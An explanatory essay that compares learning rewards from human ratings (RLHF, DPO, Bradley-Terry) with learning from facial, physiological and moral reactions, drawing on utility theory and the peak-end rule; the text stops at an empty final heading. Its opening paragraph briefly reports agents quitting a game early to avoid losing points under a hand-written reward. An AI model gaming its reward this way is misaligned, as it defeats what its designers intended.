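# Training AI on human emotional and moral reactions, compared with preference learning from human feedback

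## How AI systems learn from human ratings and human reactions

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, and a program scores the result with a number called the *reward*. To maximize the reward, an algorithm adjusts the system to take high-scoring actions more often. A designer can write a simple reward for a board game, such as one point for each win, but most of what people want from a machine is hard to reduce to such a rule. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) ask what the right reward would be for a household robot. They also collect cases of hand-written rewards going wrong, including agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

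Alternatively, the reward can come from people. They can deliberately evaluate the system's behaviour by scoring it or picking the better of two attempts. They also react to it, with a frown or a quicker pulse, even when no one asks for their opinion. Engineers can turn either kind of evidence into a reward, but deliberate evaluations have been used far more and are a core method for training chatbots.

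Suppose a clinic asks a woman to come back for a second scan, and she asks an AI assistant how worried she should be. She might rate its reply four out of five, or the app might show her two replies and ask which is better. If the app doesn't ask for feedback, her shoulders may still drop or her jaw tighten as she reads.

The *policy* is the rule the assistant uses to pick its words. In practice, it is a large neural network that gives every possible reply some probability. A *reward model* is a separate network that engineers train on human feedback to predict how highly people would rate a reply. Engineers use one because training needs rewards for far more replies than any group of people could read.

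The woman's score and her choice are *explicit feedback*, which a person gives deliberately to evaluate something. The reactions in her shoulders and jaw are *implicit feedback*, which a person gives without meaning to evaluate anything. Kaufmann and colleagues make a similar distinction and describe a trade-off. Explicit signals are easier to learn from, but implicit ones are much more plentiful and may contain finer detail about what the person wants.

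### From a choice to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the usual way to train a policy from explicit feedback. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application to language models, people picked the best of four responses, on the reasoning that someone who has already read the prompt can judge a few more options with little extra effort. The best-known account is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), in which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described how they turned the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions better.

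The InstructGPT researchers hired 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to a set of prompts. GPT-3 learned to imitate these answers, and the result was the starting policy. In the clinic example, the starting policy would then write two replies to the woman's question. Reply A would explain what a second scan is for and when the result should come, while reply B would list the diseases it might find. A contractor would read both and pick A. The reward model learns from many thousands of such choices to give higher scores to replies like A. In the last stage, the policy writes replies to new prompts and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then shifts the policy towards replies that score well, with a penalty for straying far from the starting policy. The researchers used 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT's reward model and 31,000 for the last stage, which used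 no human labels.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full-size GPT-3, and contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Ouyang and colleagues claim only that the model follows the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves. That group doesn't include the woman with the letter from the clinic, and the labeller who picks reply A is doing a job and hasn't received such a letter.

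To get from choices to numbers, researchers need an assumption about how a hidden quality produces a visible choice. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two replies, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

With equal rewards, the probability is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. With a gap of 1 in A's favour, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so people should pick A about 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Fitting the reward model works in the other direction, from recorded choices to rewards. The loss for each choice is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the reply the person picked. If the model's gap is 1 in A's favour, the loss is 0.31 when the contractor picks A and 1.31 when the contractor picks B. Training adjusts the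 network to reduce the total loss, and choices the model gave a low probability change the network most.

The formula uses only the gap between the two rewards. Adding 100 to both leaves every predicted choice the same, so the reward has no natural zero and no value that means "good enough". Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives on the screen, and all of the answers may be wrong. For example, if two replies both frighten the woman, the comparison still marks one as better.

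The formula also treats disagreement among raters as random. A fitted gap of 1 can mean that every rater leans slightly towards A but wavers, or that 73 raters in 100 firmly prefer A and 27 firmly prefer B. The reward model learns the same gap in both cases, and raters' mistakes are another source of disagreement.

The last stage has an exact target too. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the starting ones. The policy that does best on this trade-off has a simple form:

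new probability of a reply = starting probability × exp(r/β) / Z

Here r is the reply's reward, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. Suppose the starting policy has only our two replies to choose from and writes B 80% of the time, and that A's reward is higher by 1. At β = 1, the odds of A rise by a factor of e, about 2.7, and its probability goes from 20% to 40%. At β = 0.5, the factor is about 7.4 and the probability is 65%. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and the policy almost never writes B.

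β sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the starting policy. A high β keeps the assistant much as it was, while a low β lets small differences in reward largely determine which reply it gives. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text similar to what people judged, and without the penalty the policy may produce only a few high-scoring answers. Because the formula multiplies the starting policy's probability of a reply by a term based on reward, a reply that the starting policy would never write keeps a probability of zero whatever its reward. Real training only approximates this optimum.

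Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the formula in reverse. A policy and its starting point determine the reward of every reply, up to a constant that cancels when one reply's reward is subtracted from another's in the Bradley-Terry model. Engineers can therefore train the policy directly on the recorded choices, without a separate reward model. Lambert treats DPO as one of several interchangeable optimisers in current practice, where training runs through many rounds of feedback.

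Developers ask labellers to compare pairs of replies because a score out of five depends on what the labeller considers a normal answer, whereas a pair provides its own standard of comparison. Kaufmann and colleagues say comparisons reduce bias and inconsistency but provide little information per label. Some developers also ask how strongly labellers prefer one reply, on a scale of five or eight steps, but according to Lambert they commonly discard the strength of the preference and keep only the choice before they fit the reward model. Many teams now also use labels from other AI models, and Lambert says the balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest systems is unknown.

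Ordinary users mostly give feedback with a single tap. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta used the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. About 0.1% of replies get one. The team collected a million examples, oversampling hearts to make up a tenth of the set, and trained a classifier to estimate the probability that a reply would earn a heart. They used that probability as the reward. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the classifier's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the heart rates of live users. The method doesn't need pairs of replies to compare, and its reward has a fixed scale from 0 to 1. However, a missing heart is weak evidence of anything, because so few replies get one.

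### From a reaction to a reward

To use the woman's shoulders as feedback, engineers need more steps. After the reply appears, a sensor such as a camera measures her reaction. A *decoder*, a model that turns the measured signal into an estimate of her evaluation, then processes it. That estimate, or some function of it, becomes the reward.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained a neural network to infer rewards from people's facial reactions. Participants watched a simulated taxi move around a grid while a camera filmed them. The taxi earned 6 points for a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. Software extracted head position and facial muscle activity from each frame, and the network used a window of these measurements to estimate which of the three rewards had just occurred.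 The network received only these measurements, not the taxi's position or moves, so that the researchers could try it on a different task.

Training a decoder requires correct answers, which are harder to get than in RLHF, because a person's choice is itself a label but a frown isn't. Cui and colleagues tied each participant's pay to the taxi's earnings, so they could assume that participants wanted what the game rewarded. For the woman with the letter, researchers would need an independent measure of how good a reply was for her, and if they had that measure at scale, they would have less need to read her face. The approach therefore depends on a decoder trained where the answer is known also working in cases where it isn't.

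Faces are also ambiguous. Cui and colleagues point out that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. Reactions lag behind events by varying amounts, and some come early because the viewer anticipates the event. This makes *credit assignment* harder, which is the problem of working out which action a delayed reward or reaction belongs to. The researchers let the decoder's window run past the event, which builds a fixed delay into the reward. Long replies make the problem worse. If a reader tenses at the ninth line, the cause may be that line, a delayed reaction to the third, or an unrelated noise.

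The sensor can also be an EEG cap, whose electrodes record the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. When people notice an error, their EEG shows a characteristic response called the error-related potential. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) recommends this response as a stand-in for reward because it arises automatically, so nobody has to interrupt the task to give an opinion. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) used decoders for twelve people to provide such evaluations while training a policy, and supplemented the task's sparse reward with them at a weight of 0.3.

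A reward model predicts a person's rating from the reply alone, so once trained it can score a million replies without anyone present. A decoder, by contrast, needs a signal from a person for each reply it scores. Kaufmann and colleagues note that a system like the taxi experiment's needs a human in the loop throughout training. Engineers can avoid this by training another model to predict the reaction from the reply, but the result is much like RLHF, with reactions in place of ratings.

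### Valence, arousal and moral reactions

An *affective reaction* is a felt response to an event, along with its expression and the changes in body and brain that accompany it. Psychologists often describe the feeling on two axes, *valence* (how pleasant or unpleasant it is) and *arousal* (how activated the person is). Russell (2003), in *Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion*, treats the raw feeling at any moment as a single point on these axes, with valence running from agony to ecstasy and arousal from sleep to frenetic excitement. The woman's feeling is unpleasant and activated at first. A good reply might move it towards pleasant and calm, while a very funny one might make it pleasant but leave her as activated as before.

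Sensors detect arousal better than valence. *An Overview of Stress Analysis Based on Physiological Signals* associates activation of the sympathetic nervous system, which speeds the heart, with excitement and joy as well as with fear, anger and stress. A fast pulse is therefore evidence of arousal but poor evidence of valence. If engineers rewarded the assistant for slowing the woman's pulse, they would reward it both for reassuring her and for leaving her tired and low. *Arousal, valence, and the uncanny valley* treats self-report, physiology and behaviour as separate parts of an emotional response, all relevant to describing it, so bodily measures cannot replace asking her how she feels.

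Asking people how they feel also has limits. Russell argues that people have no direct access to what changed their core affect, his term for that point on the map. They attribute the change to a cause, which is often obvious, but hormones, the time of day and a week of stress at work also move the point. If the woman tenses while she reads, neither the video of her face nor her own account can show for certain whether the reply caused it. Even a perfect record of her relief would not establish whether relief is what should be maximised. That question is a version of the old dispute over experienced utility (how an outcome feels) and decision utility (the value that people's choices imply).

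A *moral reaction* is an immediate response of approval, guilt, disgust or outrage to an act that someone sees as right or wrong. A *moral judgement* is the person's stated verdict on the act, with or without reflection. Suppose the assistant suggests that the woman say nothing to her husband until the results are in. She may recoil at once, then decide ten minutes later that waiting a few days is kind and morally fine. Her recoil and her verdict would then produce opposite rewards for the same suggestion. People also call things wrong without feeling much. A system trained on moral reactions would therefore learn something different from one trained on moral judgements, though engineers could describe both as learning morality from people.

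### Deliberate signals and emotional signals

Whether a signal is deliberate is separate from whether it carries emotion. The woman's gaze and mouse movements are implicit feedback because she doesn't intend them as an evaluation. They mostly track attention and are not emotional signals. She may stare at a sentence because it comforts her, alarms her or is badly written.

Users press a thumbs-up button on purpose, which makes the feedback explicit, but the press takes a second, requires no comparison and is often an impulse. Hearts are similar. Han and colleagues found that hearts are concentrated in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and that people often use them to end a chat warmly. The Meta team calls hearts "implicit", presumably because they come from everyday use rather than paid annotation. Users still tap them deliberately, though a heart that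 means goodbye is barely an evaluation of the response.

Implicit reactions can also become explicit feedback. Cui and colleagues warn that people who know a system adapts to their facial expressions may start to perform for it. To minimize explicit feedback, they told their participants only that the recordings were for research.

| Signal | Deliberate? | When it occurs | Does it carry affect? |
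|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Yes | After reading both replies | Little; a rater can choose without feeling anything |
| Score, such as 1 to 5 | Yes | After a reply or a whole conversation | Little, unless the question is about feelings |
| Thumbs up or down | Yes, often on impulse | Just after a reply, if at all | Some, mixed with approval of the content |
| Emoji reaction | Yes, often on impulse | After a reply, often at the end of a chat | Often, though it may be a courtesy |
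| Facial expression | Mostly not, but people can pose | Before, during or after the event | Yes, but one expression has several meanings |
| Pulse | No | Over the seconds that follow | Arousal, hardly valence |
| Brain signal (EEG error response) | No | Almost as soon as the person notices an error | Uncertain; it marks a perceived error, which need not feel bad |
| Gaze and mouse movement | Mostly not | Continuously, while reading | Not in themselves; they mainly track attention |

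## What a felt reaction records and what a rating records

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism, used the word *utility* to refer to pleasure and pain. Economists today use it to mean the weight that an outcome has in a person's decisions, which they infer from the person's choices. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, call Bentham's sense *experienced utility* and the modern sense *decision utility*.

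They illustrate the difference with a man who has profound amnesia and two toasters, one normal and one that shocks him when he takes out the toast. He gasps and pulls back his hand, but by the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he doesn't care which toaster he uses. The two toasters have equal decision utility for him but very different experienced utility. A system that learned only from his choices would learn nothing about the shock, even though his gasp is evidence of it.

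Kahneman and colleagues divide experienced utility further. *Instant utility* is how pleasant or unpleasant a single moment is, and researchers can estimate it from reports made at the time or from bodily measures, including subtle facial expressions. *Remembered utility* is the person's later evaluation of the whole episode. *Total utility* is what a theorist calculates by combining the instant utility of every moment. People also have beliefs about how something will feel, called *predicted utility*. Each training signal is closest to one of these four kinds of utility.

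| Kind of utility | What it measures | Closest training signal |
|---|---|---|
| Instant | How good or bad a moment feels | Facial reaction, if the decoder reads valence correctly |
| Remembered | How good or bad an episode seems afterwards | Score at the end of a conversation |
| Predicted | How a person expects an outcome to feel | Choice between two plans before trying either |
| Decision | How much an outcome counts in a choice | A user's own choices, including the choice to come back |
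| Total | All the moments of an episode combined | None; engineers have to calculate it |

A paid labeller's choice between two replies to the woman from the clinic doesn't fit neatly into the table, because the labeller is judging what would be good for someone else. That judgement may include a guess about her feelings and a view on whether the reply is accurate.

### The peak-end rule

A score at the end of a conversation is not a reliable substitute for measuring feelings moment by moment, because people don't remember their feelings accurately. Kahneman and colleagues review experiments in which memory departs systematically from experience. People's later evaluation of an episode closely follows the average of how they felt at its most intense moment and at its end (the *peak-end rule*), and the episode's length makes almost no difference (*duration neglect*).

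In one of these studies, patients rated their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. The procedures took 23 minutes on average but varied widely in length. The peak-end average correlated at 0.67 with the patients' later ratings, while duration correlated at 0.03. For another 53 patients, an observer in the room estimated the discomfort instead, and the peak-end average of those estimates correlated at 0.71 with what the patients said afterwards. This is encouraging for efforts to read distress from the outside, but the observer watched the whole examination, and a camera in an app would record only a face.

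In the best-known demonstration, *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman and three co-authors put each participant through two trials. In the short trial, participants held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while an experimenter secretly warmed the water to 15°C, which was still painful but less so for most of them. The long trial therefore contained all the pain of the short one, plus more. Participants later learned that they would have to repeat one of the trials, and they chose which.

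Of the 32 participants in the main experiment, 69% chose the long trial. They had reported their pain continuously on a scale from 0 to 14. Reported pain fell by at least two points during the last 30 seconds for 21 of them, and 17 of those 21 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the other 11. In a repeat with 37 new people, who didn't report their pain during the trials, 65% chose the long one. Most participants correctly recalled how long each trial lasted, and all of them pulled their hands out as soon as they could, so neither bad memory for time nor a taste for endurance explains the result.

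A score given at the end of a conversation could have the same bias. Suppose a perfect sensor records the woman's discomfort during each minute, from 0 (none) to 10. In the longer version, the assistant keeps talking for two more minutes while she calms down.

| Conversation | Discomfort by minute | Sum | Peak-end average | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 2, 5, 8, 7 | 22 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
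| Longer | 2, 5, 8, 7, 4, 1 | 27 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The longer conversation contains more discomfort, but if she follows the peak-end rule, she will remember it as the better one. A reward based on the sum of her reactions at each moment would therefore favour the shorter conversation, while a reward based on the score she gives afterwards would favour the longer one.

Some decisions that seem technical can reverse the first of these rankings. If engineers average the moments instead of adding them, the longer conversation ranks first, because 4.5 is lower than 5.5. It also ranks first if they move the zero point so that a decoder reports discomfort relative to a typical level of 5, because the shorter conversation then sums to 2 and the longer one to −3. The Bradley-Terry model works without a zero point, but summed reactions need a true one, or every extra minute adds an arbitrary amount.

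Kahneman and colleagues argue that feelings have a natural zero, the state that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, much as water can feel neither hot nor cold. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, doubts that this zero stays fixed, because people adapt to their circumstances. For example, someone who becomes rich enough to eat caviar may enjoy tuna less than before.

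When the recording stops also matters. After a cold-water trial, participants dried their hands and the pain stopped, but the woman's worry may continue after she closes the app. If her discomfort stays at 7 for two minutes after the shorter conversation, her total over the six minutes is 36, against 27 for the longer one. By both the total and her later score, the assistant should then have kept talking, but a camera that runs only during the chat would miss the two minutes that make the shorter conversation's total higher.

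The format of a rating affects duration neglect too. In unpublished experiments that Kahneman and colleagues describe, people who saw a short and a long pain profile together almost always chose the short one. When people judged a series of profiles one at a time, most followed the peak-end rule. Labellers who see two complete conversations side by side might therefore notice that one drags on, while a user who scores a single conversation from memory might not.

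Good memories can also be produced deliberately. For half of the 682 colonoscopy patients in one trial, doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute after the examination. The extra minute was mildly uncomfortable, but the patients who had it rated the whole procedure as less bad. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, asks whether doctors should do this, given that it causes more pain. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, argues that such results pose no serious ethical dilemma. The researchers ran the trial to see whether a better memory would make patients more willing to return for further examinations. Neither the sum of the patients' moment-by-moment experiences nor their ratings include that benefit. An assistant trained on end-of-chat scores would learn to end chats pleasantly whether or not doing so had any such benefit.

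All of these episodes were short, the participants were passive, and no episode mixed pleasant and unpleasant moments. Kahneman and colleagues call the findings illustrative for these reasons. A conversation with a chatbot differs in all three ways, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

### Wanting, liking and predicting

Choices can also depart from feelings because wanting something and enjoying it depend on partly separate processes in the brain. Cindy Wyvell and Kent Berridge showed this in rats in 2000. The rats learned to press a lever for sugar, and separately learned that a cue meant sugar was coming. The researchers then injected amphetamine into the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in motivation. When the cue appeared, the drugged rats pressed the lever much more than usual, which showed that they wanted the sugar more. But when they tasted sugar, they made no more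 of the mouth and tongue movements that researchers use as a sign of liking.

A return visit to an app, like the lever press, shows that the user wanted more but not that the user enjoyed it. Recommender systems that rank posts by engagement rely on such signals. A facial reaction might in principle distinguish wanting from enjoyment, though applying findings from drugged rats to people on their phones is a large extrapolation. Duration neglect could also explain some of the return visits. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that it helps explain why some addicts don't regret their addiction, because brief intense pleasures dominate their memories and long stretches of mild misery hardly count.

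People are also poor at *affective forecasting*, or predicting their own feelings. In two experiments that Kahneman and Jackie Snell published in 1992, participants could not predict how their liking for ice cream, low-fat yogurt or a piece of music would change over a week of repeatedly eating or hearing it. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that such errors arise partly because people judge a lasting state by imagining the change into it. For example, people estimate the well-being of someone who has lived with paraplegia for years by picturing the accident that caused it.

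Many ratings depend on forecasts like these. If the app asks the woman beforehand whether she wants a frank answer or a gentle one, she has to guess how each would make her feel and for how long. She might choose the gentle one because she pictures the fright a frank answer would cause but not the calmer days after it. A labeller has to make the same guess about a stranger.

Mitrouchev argues that the general distinction between decision utility and experienced utility is intuitively appealing but lacks significant evidence, and that economists may have to return to choices as their measure of welfare. The cold-water result is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of this view, since most participants chose the option with more pain. His doubt is more convincing for larger decisions, because much of the experimental evidence concerns cold hands, unpleasant noises and yogurt. Kahneman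 and colleagues expected people's choices to maximise experienced utility fairly well in many situations and fail badly in others.

### Why a reply that hurts can be right

The evidence so far counts mostly against choices and scores. But what a person feels depends on what they believe at the time, which can be false. Suppose the woman's letter says that the first scan showed something suspicious, and she asks what that means. One reply tells her that it is a routine phrase and she needn't worry. The other explains that the doctors want to rule out cancer and that she should keep the appointment. Her shoulders will relax when she reads the false reply and tighten when she reads the accurate one.

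False reassurance can feel exactly like true reassurance when she reads it, so even a perfect decoder couldn't tell them apart. The difference may show in her feelings months later, if she skips the scan and a tumour grows, but the engineers would then have to trace her distress back to one reply among thousands. A labeller who knows some medicine, or looks the phrase up, can mark the first reply as wrong the same afternoon.

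Someone who thinks only feelings matter can accept this, because the honest reply prevents more suffering later and the sensor stops recording too soon to capture that. But this explanation fails if the illness is untreatable and the news would only make her remaining months more frightening. She might still want to know, because she has a daughter to provide for or doesn't want to be deceived. If she rates the honest reply higher, her rating reflects an aim that adding up her own pleasant and unpleasant moments would leave out.

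*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) separates three things that researchers call a preference: a disposition to choose one option over another, a greater liking for it, and a judgement that it is better all things considered. People base judgements of this last kind on reasons, such as a wish to avoid pain or a belief that an action is honest. In RLHF, labellers usually answer a narrower question, such as how well a response follows the instructions. Tan and colleagues call this a judgement of "goodness-of-a-kind", because it measures the response against a particular standard. A labeller can apply that standard to a painful reply without feeling any pain.

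The wording of the question therefore determines much of what the label means. In an example from Tan and colleagues, developers ask users whether they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Their answers are reasonable evidence of what users would enjoy, but poor evidence of whether the model should generate the stories, since nobody asked about the writers. Similarly, the two answers about the scan could get opposite labels depending on whether people are asked "Which reply would make you feel better?" or "Which reply would you want a good doctor to give?"

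A comparison also omits most of the reasoning behind it. One labeller may pick the honest reply because it is accurate and another because it is shorter, but their labels are identical. A reward model trained on these labels might learn to favour either accuracy or brevity, since both fit the data equally well. Tan and colleagues argue that without the reasons, a system is unlikely to extend people's preferences to new situations in ways they would endorse.

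### Can feelings be added up?

Suppose that engineers choose feelings as the target anyway and can measure them well. They still need some justification for adding them up. Kahneman and colleagues supply one as a mathematical proof, which begins with three assumptions about how the total utility of an episode should behave:

- Adding a stretch of neutral feeling doesn't change the total.
- Raising instant utility at any moment never lowers the total.
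- Replacing one part of an episode with a better part makes the whole episode better, whatever comes before or after it.

The last assumption is a form of *separability*, meaning that each stretch of time contributes its value independently of the others. If all three hold, then

total utility = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

Here u(t) is instant utility at time t. The function v converts it into value; v never decreases as u(t) rises, and it equals zero when the feeling is neutral. With a stronger assumption about the scale, v is no longer needed, and total utility is the area under the curve of feeling over time. In the clinic example, the extra minutes at 4 and 1 are both unpleasant, so they cannot improve the total, whatever form v takes.

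Reinforcement learning commonly adds up rewards over time in the same way. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, notes the resemblance to act utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. He expects such systems to be easier to align with moral theories that maximise something than with theories of rights, which forbid some acts however much good they would do. Engineers who use summed feelings as a system's reward adopt something close to Bentham's theory, perhaps without meaning to.

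Separability implies that the order of the moments doesn't affect how bad a conversation is, which many people would reject. If the six minutes of discomfort in the longer conversation were rearranged as 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, the woman would grow steadily more frightened and the chat would end at its worst point. On the theory of Kahneman and colleagues, the two versions are equally bad because the sum is still 27, even though the peak-end average rises from 4.5 to 8.

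Mitrouchev objects to separability with the example of a man who plays football and drinks a beer. If he plays first, his enjoyment is 6 for the game and 7 for the beer, a total of 13. If he drinks first, it is 5 for the beer and −3 for the game, a total of 2. The totals differ because the order changes his feelings, which the theory already allows for. Kahneman and colleagues apply separability to feelings, not events, and assume that instant utility includes every effect of what came before. The rearranged conversation is a harder case for them because the feelings are identical and only their order changes. Mitrouchev suggests that separability holds when episodes are far enough apart in time not to influence each other, which would exclude the minutes of a single chat.

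The theory also requires *time neutrality*, meaning that a moment counts equally whenever it occurs. Kahneman and colleagues defend this because discounting the future favours acts with immediate benefits and long-term harms. Mitrouchev replies that people may have personal reasons to give some hours more weight than others, such as an evening at home over a morning at work. He also presents the philosopher Derek Parfit's answer to such preferences. Parfit imagined a man who doesn't care about any pain he will feel on future Tuesdays, and so would choose agony on a Tuesday over much milder pain on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational because the day of the week is no reason to care less. Most people find the case convincing, but it doesn't show that every unequal weighting is as arbitrary.

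Engineers often violate time neutrality without debating it. Many reinforcement learning systems discount later rewards to make training more stable. With a discount of 1% per step, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value. Such a system would tend to favour quick comfort over greater relief much later.

Kahneman eventually lost confidence in instant utility as a goal. In a 2018 interview that Mitrouchev quotes, he said he had become convinced that people want to be satisfied with their lives, judged by the story they remember, more than they want to be happy from moment to moment. If he was right, remembered utility may be the better target, and a score given after the conversation would be closer to it than a video of a face. But people don't always stand by their memories, since they choose the profile with less pain when they see the two pain profiles together.

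### Can preferences be the target?

AI researchers rarely defend the use of preferences in this much detail. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values and 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values. The second figure is less reliable, because pairs of annotators agreed about 75% of the time on that question, compared with 86% on the first. The team found the papers by searching for work that cites four well-known alignment papers, most of them about RLHF, which probably raised the share that relies on preferences.

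Tan and colleagues argue that preferences are not an adequate target in general, partly because people sometimes neither prefer one of two options nor regard them as equal. The woman may be unable to rank a reply that spares her a week of fear against one that gives her a week to prepare. If the two were exactly equal, a slight improvement in either would make her prefer it, but in a case like hers it wouldn't. The Bradley-Terry model can't represent this because it gives every reply a single number, so any two replies are either equal or ranked.

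Preferences also change, and not always because people have learned something. Tan and colleagues cite the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who pointed out that people adapt their preferences to what is available to them, including under oppression. An assistant that serves a user for years will influence what the user wants, and satisfying those preferences is not obviously a success. Recording feelings with a camera would not solve this problem, because people also get used to bad conditions and stop reacting to them.

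Tan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards, rather than preferences, that suit their role and are agreed on by the people they affect. On their account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what the user values, leaves hard choices to the user, and may refuse a request to harm others. They still accept rewards learned from preferences in narrow tasks, such as planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people are willing to trade one value against another.

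A defender of ratings can accept much of this, because labels can be useful without being the target. Tan and colleagues themselves say that existing RLHF mostly teaches models to meet standards such as helpfulness and truthfulness, though its developers describe it as learning preferences. On this view, developers should keep collecting comparisons but take more care over what they ask and whom they ask. They would still have to choose the standards, and Gabriel argues that no amount of data about people's choices can settle which ones to use, since people can choose badly.

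The same argument applies to data about feelings, but a defender of reactions can make a more modest claim. Kahneman and colleagues limit their theory to situations in which "a separate value judgment" has already made experience a relevant criterion, and medical pain is one of their main examples. A standard for assistants could forbid causing needless distress. To apply it, developers would need evidence of distress, and scores can miss distress that users have forgotten or that a pleasant ending has obscured. Reactions could supply some of that evidence, but someone would have to decide on other grounds how much distress an accurate answer is worth.

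## Facial reactions as reward

Cui and colleagues built their taxi experiment to test whether a machine could learn from facial reactions that people give without trying to teach. In earlier systems, people had deliberately trained an agent with their expressions. As far as Cui and colleagues knew, theirs was the first attempt to learn from people who had no instructions to teach or react.

### From video to policy

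The camera filmed each participant at 30 frames a second. A single frame can't show a nod, so the researchers measured how fast the head was moving back and forth, as well as head position and facial muscle activity. They merged groups of neighbouring frames, keeping the highest value of each measurement so that brief twitches still counted.

The decoder took 13 of these merged frames and gave a probability to each of the three possible rewards (+6, −1 and −5). During training, it also predicted the gestures, such as frowns, nods and eye-rolls, that two of the researchers had marked in the video. This extra task improved its reward predictions, probably because it had so few examples to learn from.

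One estimate from a face is weak evidence, so the system combined many. The taxi started out knowing that passengers, roadblocks and parked cars were worth +6, −1 and −5 in some order, which leaves six possible orders. Suppose the taxi picks up a passenger, and the decoder, using the viewer's face, gives 50% to +6, 30% to −1 and 20% to −5. The chance that passengers are worth +6 then rises from one in three to 50%. If the next two pickups produce the same estimate, Bayes' rule raises it to 66% and then 78%:

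0.5³ / (0.5³ + 0.3³ + 0.2³) = 0.125 / 0.160 ≈ 0.78

The taxi plans its route assuming the most likely order is correct, the viewer reacts to the new route, and the cycle repeats. Combining weak estimates gives a reliable conclusion only if their errors are independent. If a viewer grins every time the taxi hits a car, for example, each crash will raise the probability the taxi assigns to the wrong order.

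### Which action caused the reaction?

The calculation also assumes that the system knows which event the viewer reacted to. Engineers had already met this problem with buttons. TAMER, a method that Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced, trains an agent from a person's button presses alone. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, explain how it spreads each press over the agent's recent actions, according to how long people usually take to respond. Let f(x) be the probability density of a delay of x seconds. An action that began b seconds before the press and ended a seconds before it receives

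credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = a to x = b

Suppose that each action takes one second and that 20% of button presses come within a second of the action's end, 50% in the next second and 30% in the one after that. A person presses the approval button (+1) at the end of action 3 and the disapproval button (−1) at the end of action 4.

| Action | Share of the +1 | Share of the −1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
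| 1 | +0.3 | 0 | +0.3 |
| 2 | +0.5 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| 3 | +0.2 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The agent learns from the totals. Most of the praise went to action 2 and most of the blame to action 3, but the two presses partly cancel for any action that received both.

Facial reactions are harder to match to events because they can also come before the event. Cui and colleagues found that reactions were likely to begin anywhere from 2.8 seconds before an event to 3.6 seconds after it, with frowns and nods typically starting about 1.5 seconds after. An automatic search for the best window within that range selected one that started at the event, so the final decoder did not use facial movements from before it.

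TAMER also treats every press as feedback on the agent, but a person's expression can change because of anything they see, hear or remember. In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this by leaving a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for about three weeks and filming 49 people who used it. The robot made 43 errors, some of them planned, and people reacted to all but one. The first reaction came 18.8 seconds after the error on average, with a standard deviation of 36.6 seconds. A few very slow reactions probably raise that average, but they came long after the taxi decoder's window would have closed. People also smiled and talked because of companions, passers-by and their phones, and they used their phones in 38% of the interactions.

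A single error could set off several reactions. In one case, the robot dropped a coffee capsule, went through the motions of loading it into the machine anyway, and brewed a cup of hot water. The customers' comments grew more pointed as the robot continued. A system that attributed reactions to the most recent action would learn that brewing was the mistake. Of the 22 errors that the robot didn't recover from immediately, 64% drew further reactions later. Some returning customers also reacted when nothing went wrong, because they had learned to expect a failure at that point.

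Judging individual moves is harder still. Cui and colleagues tried to train their decoder to estimate how good each of the taxi's moves was, including moves that earned nothing at the time. The network fitted the training videos but did no better on new ones than guessing the average. The researchers suspect this is because consecutive moves come with almost identical stretches of video, even when one is good and the next is bad. The same problem would probably arise with sentences in a chatbot's reply, since readers don't pause to react to each one.

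### The taxi and the recycling robot

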